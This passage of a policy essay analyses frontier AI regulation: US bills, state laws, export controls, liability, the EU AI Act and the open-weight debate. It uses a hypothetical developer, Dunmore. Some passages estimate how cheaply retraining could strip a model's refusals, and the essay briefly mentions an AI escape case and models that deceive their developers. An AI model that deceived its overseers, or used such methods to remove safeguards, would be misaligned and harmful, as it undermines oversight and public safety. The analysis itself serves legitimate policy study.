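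On December 3 the companies and the administration's task force agreed on the first deadlines. The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and to set control standards and have their boards review compliance in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditor deadline is a year ahead of the audits in Illinois. Auditors who start before the "key areas" that the new controls are supposed to monitor are defined will have little to audit against, and the Chinese news report *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (凤凰网, 2026) notes that nobody has yet fully defined them.

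The accord has no legal penalty, but state law could give it some legal force. If Dunmore signed the accord and copied the promise of outside audits into its California framework, the state could fine the company for failing to hire the auditors.

### Three bills in Congress

Three federal proposals, none of them law as of December 4, would go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

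Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much like the FDA-style proposals. Both bills would leave testing to independent organisations.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models both before internal use and before release. It is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as testing models before internal use, so it best fits the escape case. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect allow it to forbid fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when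 their models took unintended actions against third parties.

Maloy is the only Republican formally backing any of the three bills. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, they would begin in the middle of 2028.

Earlier drafts show how the choice of trigger changes which developers are covered. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, described in *Congress moves at tech pace*, an article on the forum LessWrong, also started at 10^26 operations. But it defined a large developer as one with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. That definition would cover a laboratory that spends heavily and sells little, which the states' $500 million test can miss. A laboratory with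 no sales would still escape the large developer's duties. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a draft from June did not require a critical safety incident to involve actual harm, which is more sensible than the states' approach. The same draft left out models that deceive their developers.

### Whether the states' laws conflict

Critics of state legislation say developers will face a different law in every state. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The federal draft of June 2026 would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

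The objection is weak so far. The three states share the same thresholds and most of the same duties, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that together they amount to a national framework. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so few large developers could do without them. Dunmore could comply with all three laws by meeting the shortest reporting deadline and hiring an auditor. The objection will get stronger if New York's regulator and California's annual review start changing the definitions separately. Hashim and colleagues find it remarkable that no current federal bill would override stronger state laws.

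### Whether the companies write their own rules

Another worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. The revenue thresholds largely address the concern that the rules will shut out small competitors.

The concern that large companies will obtain weak rules for themselves is harder to answer. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic had publicly supported letting the government block unsafe models, so the criticism is serious if Hashim reads the draft correctly. Legislators need the companies' technical knowledge, but they can reduce the risk of weak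 rules by having someone other than the companies write the tests, which the SAFE AI Act would do and the state laws do not.

### Disclosure without the power to stop

The most important objection to the state laws is that they let officials learn about a danger without letting them stop it. If Dunmore honestly reported in its framework that its next model might help a novice make a pathogen, and that it intended to release the model anyway, California could not use SB 53 to prevent the release. The state could act only if the decision broke the framework or if Dunmore had misled the public. Even then, it could recover no more than $1 million per violation, which is less than many frontier developers earn in an hour or two on a good day.

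Defenders can reply that disclosure helps people who do have power. In a negligence case, a judge can measure Dunmore's conduct against its published framework, and a company that ignored its own safeguards would find it hard to claim that it took reasonable care. Legislators can also use the reports to write better laws, and a duty to disclose is easier to defend under the First Amendment than a ban on release. These are good reasons to have such laws, but disclosure helps least with the first catastrophe, because the lawsuit comes afterwards and the better statute may take years.

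The EU's power to withdraw a model addresses more of the objection, but the Commission would normally use it only once the model was on the market. A state could go further, with fairly little added burden, by letting an official who receives a worrying summary of internal use order a short pause while outside experts examine the model. Dunmore would still have every copy of the model on its own servers, so it could obey the order.

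## What changes when the weights are published

A developer that hosts its model can switch the model off for everyone if a regulator orders it to. Once Dunmore posts the weights of Dunmore 3 publicly, it can switch off only its own copy. Posting the weights also changes Dunmore's position in every legal category, and in several its obligations become lighter even though the model is now harder to control. A developer can therefore change its obligations by choosing how to release a model.

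### Leaving the export rules

The change is greatest in export law. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) stop applying to unclassified technology or software once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough. The section does not mention model weights, but it should apply to them whether they count as technology or software, since it covers both. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also expressly excluded published weights from the control on weights it introduced in January 2025.

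Whether a model counts as published can depend on its licence, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) pointed out. The weights would probably stay under the EAR if Dunmore let anyone download them but forbade redistribution, or if it sent them only to researchers it had vetted. The rule therefore puts fewer controls on unrestricted release, which is riskier. This makes little difference while most weights need no export licence, but it would matter if BIS brought back the old control or sent Dunmore a letter like the one Anthropic received.

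Some published encryption software remains subject to the EAR, as do published files for making certain guns if they are ready to load into a 3D printer or similar machine. The gun exception shows that BIS can keep controlling a file after publication if it considers the file dangerous enough.

Publishing the weights also gives Dunmore a better First Amendment argument. Dunmore would be addressing the public, as Daniel Bernstein wanted to do with his encryption program, so requiring it to get permission first would look much more like a prior restraint.

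### Liability after someone retrains the model

In the United States, strict liability requires commercial distribution but not a sale. The Restatement includes free products that a company supplies to promote some other business. If Dunmore posted the weights to attract customers to its paid hosting, a court could well treat the company as a distributor.

Victims would have more trouble holding a developer liable for changes that other people make to its model. In 1980 New York's highest court rejected a design claim against the maker of a plastic-moulding machine because the injured worker's employer had cut a hole in the machine's safety gate. In 1998, in the case of a teenager who lost a hand in a meat grinder, the same court held that a manufacturer might still have to warn users about the danger of removing a guard. Such a warning would not stop people who remove a model's safeguards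 on purpose.

A claimant could answer that an open-weight model is easier to alter than a machine. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, an essay on biological risk, argues that users can remove safety training with minimal technical effort. New York also makes an exception for products whose makers deliberately designed them to work without the safety feature. A licence that invites everyone to modify the model might bring Dunmore close to that exception.

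The EU's new product liability directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption does not apply if the supplier charges for the software. A company that builds exempt software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects, and the volunteer who wrote it is not. It is uncertain whether Dunmore's weights would qualify, because the directive's preamble describes software with openly shared source code, and Dunmore would probably keep its training code and data private.

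Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer too. Dunmore would remain liable for defects present when it released the model, unless it was exempt. But "control" includes changes that the manufacturer authorises. A claimant could argue that a permissive licence authorises every later version, which would make Dunmore responsible for other people's modifications. A court might resist that reading, since it would make commercial open releases extremely risky.

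*Responsibility follows control* argues that each rule should target whoever controls a part of the system, as road law sets separate duties for car makers, drivers and bars. This divides duties sensibly among companies that a court can find, but it works badly in the publication case, where nobody can identify the group that retrained Dunmore 3 and controlled the attack on the water systems. Dunmore was the last party within the law's reach to control the model, and it gave up that control when it posted the weights.

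### Medical products and the EU's AI Act

Medical device duties still fall on whoever builds the medical product. If the maker of the heart app downloads Dunmore 3 instead of renting access to it, the maker must still show that the app is safe, perhaps with less help from Dunmore. This is easier in one respect, because a downloaded model stays the same until the app maker changes it, while Dunmore could alter a hosted model at any time. But if Dunmore later finds a dangerous flaw, it can't repair the downloaded copy.

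Infrastructure duties mostly depend on running a service, so they don't transfer with the published weights either. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would cover only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system. Dunmore would probably be exempt if it gave the model away and sold no access to it.

The EU's AI Act excuses developers of open-source general-purpose models from preparing technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer also may not charge for the model or forbid commercial use. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

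This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Dunmore 3 is such a model, so Dunmore would have the same duties to evaluate it and reduce its risks whether or not the company published the weights. This limit is sensible because a free licence does not make a model less dangerous. The smaller model that Dunmore distilled from Dunmore 3 took 7.6 × 10^24 operations and could qualify for the exemption. The table shows how Dunmore's choices about the smaller model would affect three sets of duties.

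| Release of the smaller model | Weights under the EAR | EU product liability | AI Act documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid hosted access | Yes | Applies | Required |
| Weights for vetted researchers, who may not share them | Yes | Probably applies | Required |
| Weights posted free for any use | No | May not apply if the release is non-commercial | Not required |
| Weights posted, but large companies must pay | No, if anyone may share them | Applies | Required |

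Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a model also takes over a developer's duties, but normally only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For Dunmore 3, that is about 3.7 × 10^25 operations. Retraining all its 400 billion parameters on 100 million tokens would take 2.4 × 10^20 operations, roughly 155,000 times less, and might be enough to remove the model's refusals. California's SB 53 likewise applies only to developers who themselves use enough computation to pass its threshold. Someone who makes the model dangerous in this way may therefore have no duties under either law.

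### A control on the decision to publish

BIS could add powerful model weights to the exceptions in section 734.7, as it did with gun files. Dunmore would then need a licence to post them. It would probably challenge the rule as a prior restraint, but the permanence of publication could help the government. In 2016 a federal appeals court voted two to one against suspending State Department restrictions on posting gun files while a lawsuit continued. The majority reasoned that the files would stay online essentially forever even if the government later won, while the publisher's loss from waiting would be temporary. The court did not decide whether the restrictions violated the First Amendment.

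Export licensing is still an awkward way to make this decision. BIS normally considers who will receive an item, but anyone can download a public file. If BIS required Dunmore to check each person who downloaded the weights, the release would no longer be open. Just Security objects to export controls on open models partly for that reason, and recommends deciding model by model. That seems right, but such decisions need a test of what the model can do, and the export rules do not contain one.

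Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work at "the right chokepoints". Advanced chips are an obvious candidate, since a developer needs thousands of them to train a frontier model. Restricting chips is much less useful for stopping people from running a model that is already public. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Dunmore 3 take up 400 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single server with eight of them could run the model, while the November 2026 rule on rented computing starts at about 750 such chips. Chip controls can therefore delay the next dangerous open model, or limit how many copies a group runs, but they would not have prevented the attack on the water systems.

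### The dispute of summer 2026

In August 2025 the White House seemed firmly in favour of open models. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that the US opposed export controls on them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). The White House's support became less certain in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) reports that some officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on companies that had distilled American models.

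Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies responded on July 24 with an open letter. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, although they mostly sell closed models, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes. Anthropic did not sign. The letter had more than 270 signatories by August 3, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

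Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier-model prices for every task. It also argues that customers can keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier, and that outsiders can look for flaws a closed developer might miss or hide. The signatories concede that a developer cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

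Publishing a model's weights helps researchers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can change and study open models more freely (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Outsiders who only have hosted access can seldom examine a model's internal workings or test what happens when its safeguards are removed.

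Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called open models without dangerous abilities a public good and denied ever supporting a ban. Amodei argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop terrorists or the Chinese army. He proposed tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubted that wide access necessarily favours defenders, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence could take years.

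Critics suspected a commercial motive. Techdirt's Mike Masnick argued that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open models good. He also found its complaints about distillation hypocritical because it had trained its own models on other people's work. The law firm Mishcon de Reya called Anthropic's position defensible in principle but noted that it came from a well-funded company. Anthropic stands to gain from weaker competition, but that doesn't refute the argument about biology.

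The letter is more persuasive about software, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and fix it within days, but the defender's advantage still depends on how quickly people install the fix. Amodei's argument is stronger for pathogens, because one mistaken release could help attackers for years before a vaccine was ready.

The same test would affect open and closed models differently. Dunmore could pass a test of its hosted model partly because its filters catch dangerous answers. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave those filters out, so testers should remove them before testing a model whose weights will be published. Some models would then be safe enough to host but not to publish. This would disadvantage open developers, but it would reflect a real difference in risk.

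The US government's voluntary review of new frontier models, by contrast, would leave out open-weight models made by American companies, Hess (2026) reported in August in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. Tech Policy Press agrees with the industry that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but argues that they should still face duties to reduce risk. The exclusion is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a review before release is most valuable when the developer cannot correct a mistake afterwards.

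### What a ban would have to stop

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. The answers depend on what the government bans. It could stop American developers from publishing weights, because it knows who they are. Stopping people from using a foreign model would be much harder, because they may already have copies and someone can retrain and rename a copy. Large companies would probably obey, so the ban would be least effective against the people it was most important to stop. A government can more easily restrict what it buys. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes how the Pentagon ordered DeepSeek's models off its systems.

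Open weights offer some independence to a country without a frontier developer. In June 2026, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two Claude models. A ministry running its own copy of an open model would not have lost access in this way. Lawfare reports that foreign developers were soon advertising open models as free of export-control risk. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, warns that curbing American open models would push the world towards Chinese ones. But Sharma argues that China gives away weights and then sells the technology around them, so a ministry that adopts Chinese models might come to depend on Chinese technology instead.

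### Removing an ability before release

A developer can also make a model less dangerous before publishing it. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. Unlike a filter on Moonshot's servers, this change is present in every copy of the model. But the previous model scored 33 percent, so on these figures the removal took away about a sixth of the possible gain over that model, and the new model is still much better at hacking.

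Other methods might do more. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, discusses unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, and tamper resistance, which tries to make safeguards harder to train away. A tester could check such methods by retraining the model with as much money as a serious attacker might spend. If a few thousand dollars of extra training restored the hacking skill that Kimi K3.1 Pro had lost, leaving out the cyberattack material would have delayed attackers only briefly.

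Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, twelve days after it released the model, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). During such a gap, a developer can watch how customers misuse the hosted version and let outsiders test it, while it can still cancel the publication. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan et al., 2025) similarly favours a range of release options over a choice between open and closed. Under section 734.7, however, the export rules would apply to Dunmore's weights during that trial period, and Dunmore could avoid them by publishing the weights immediately.
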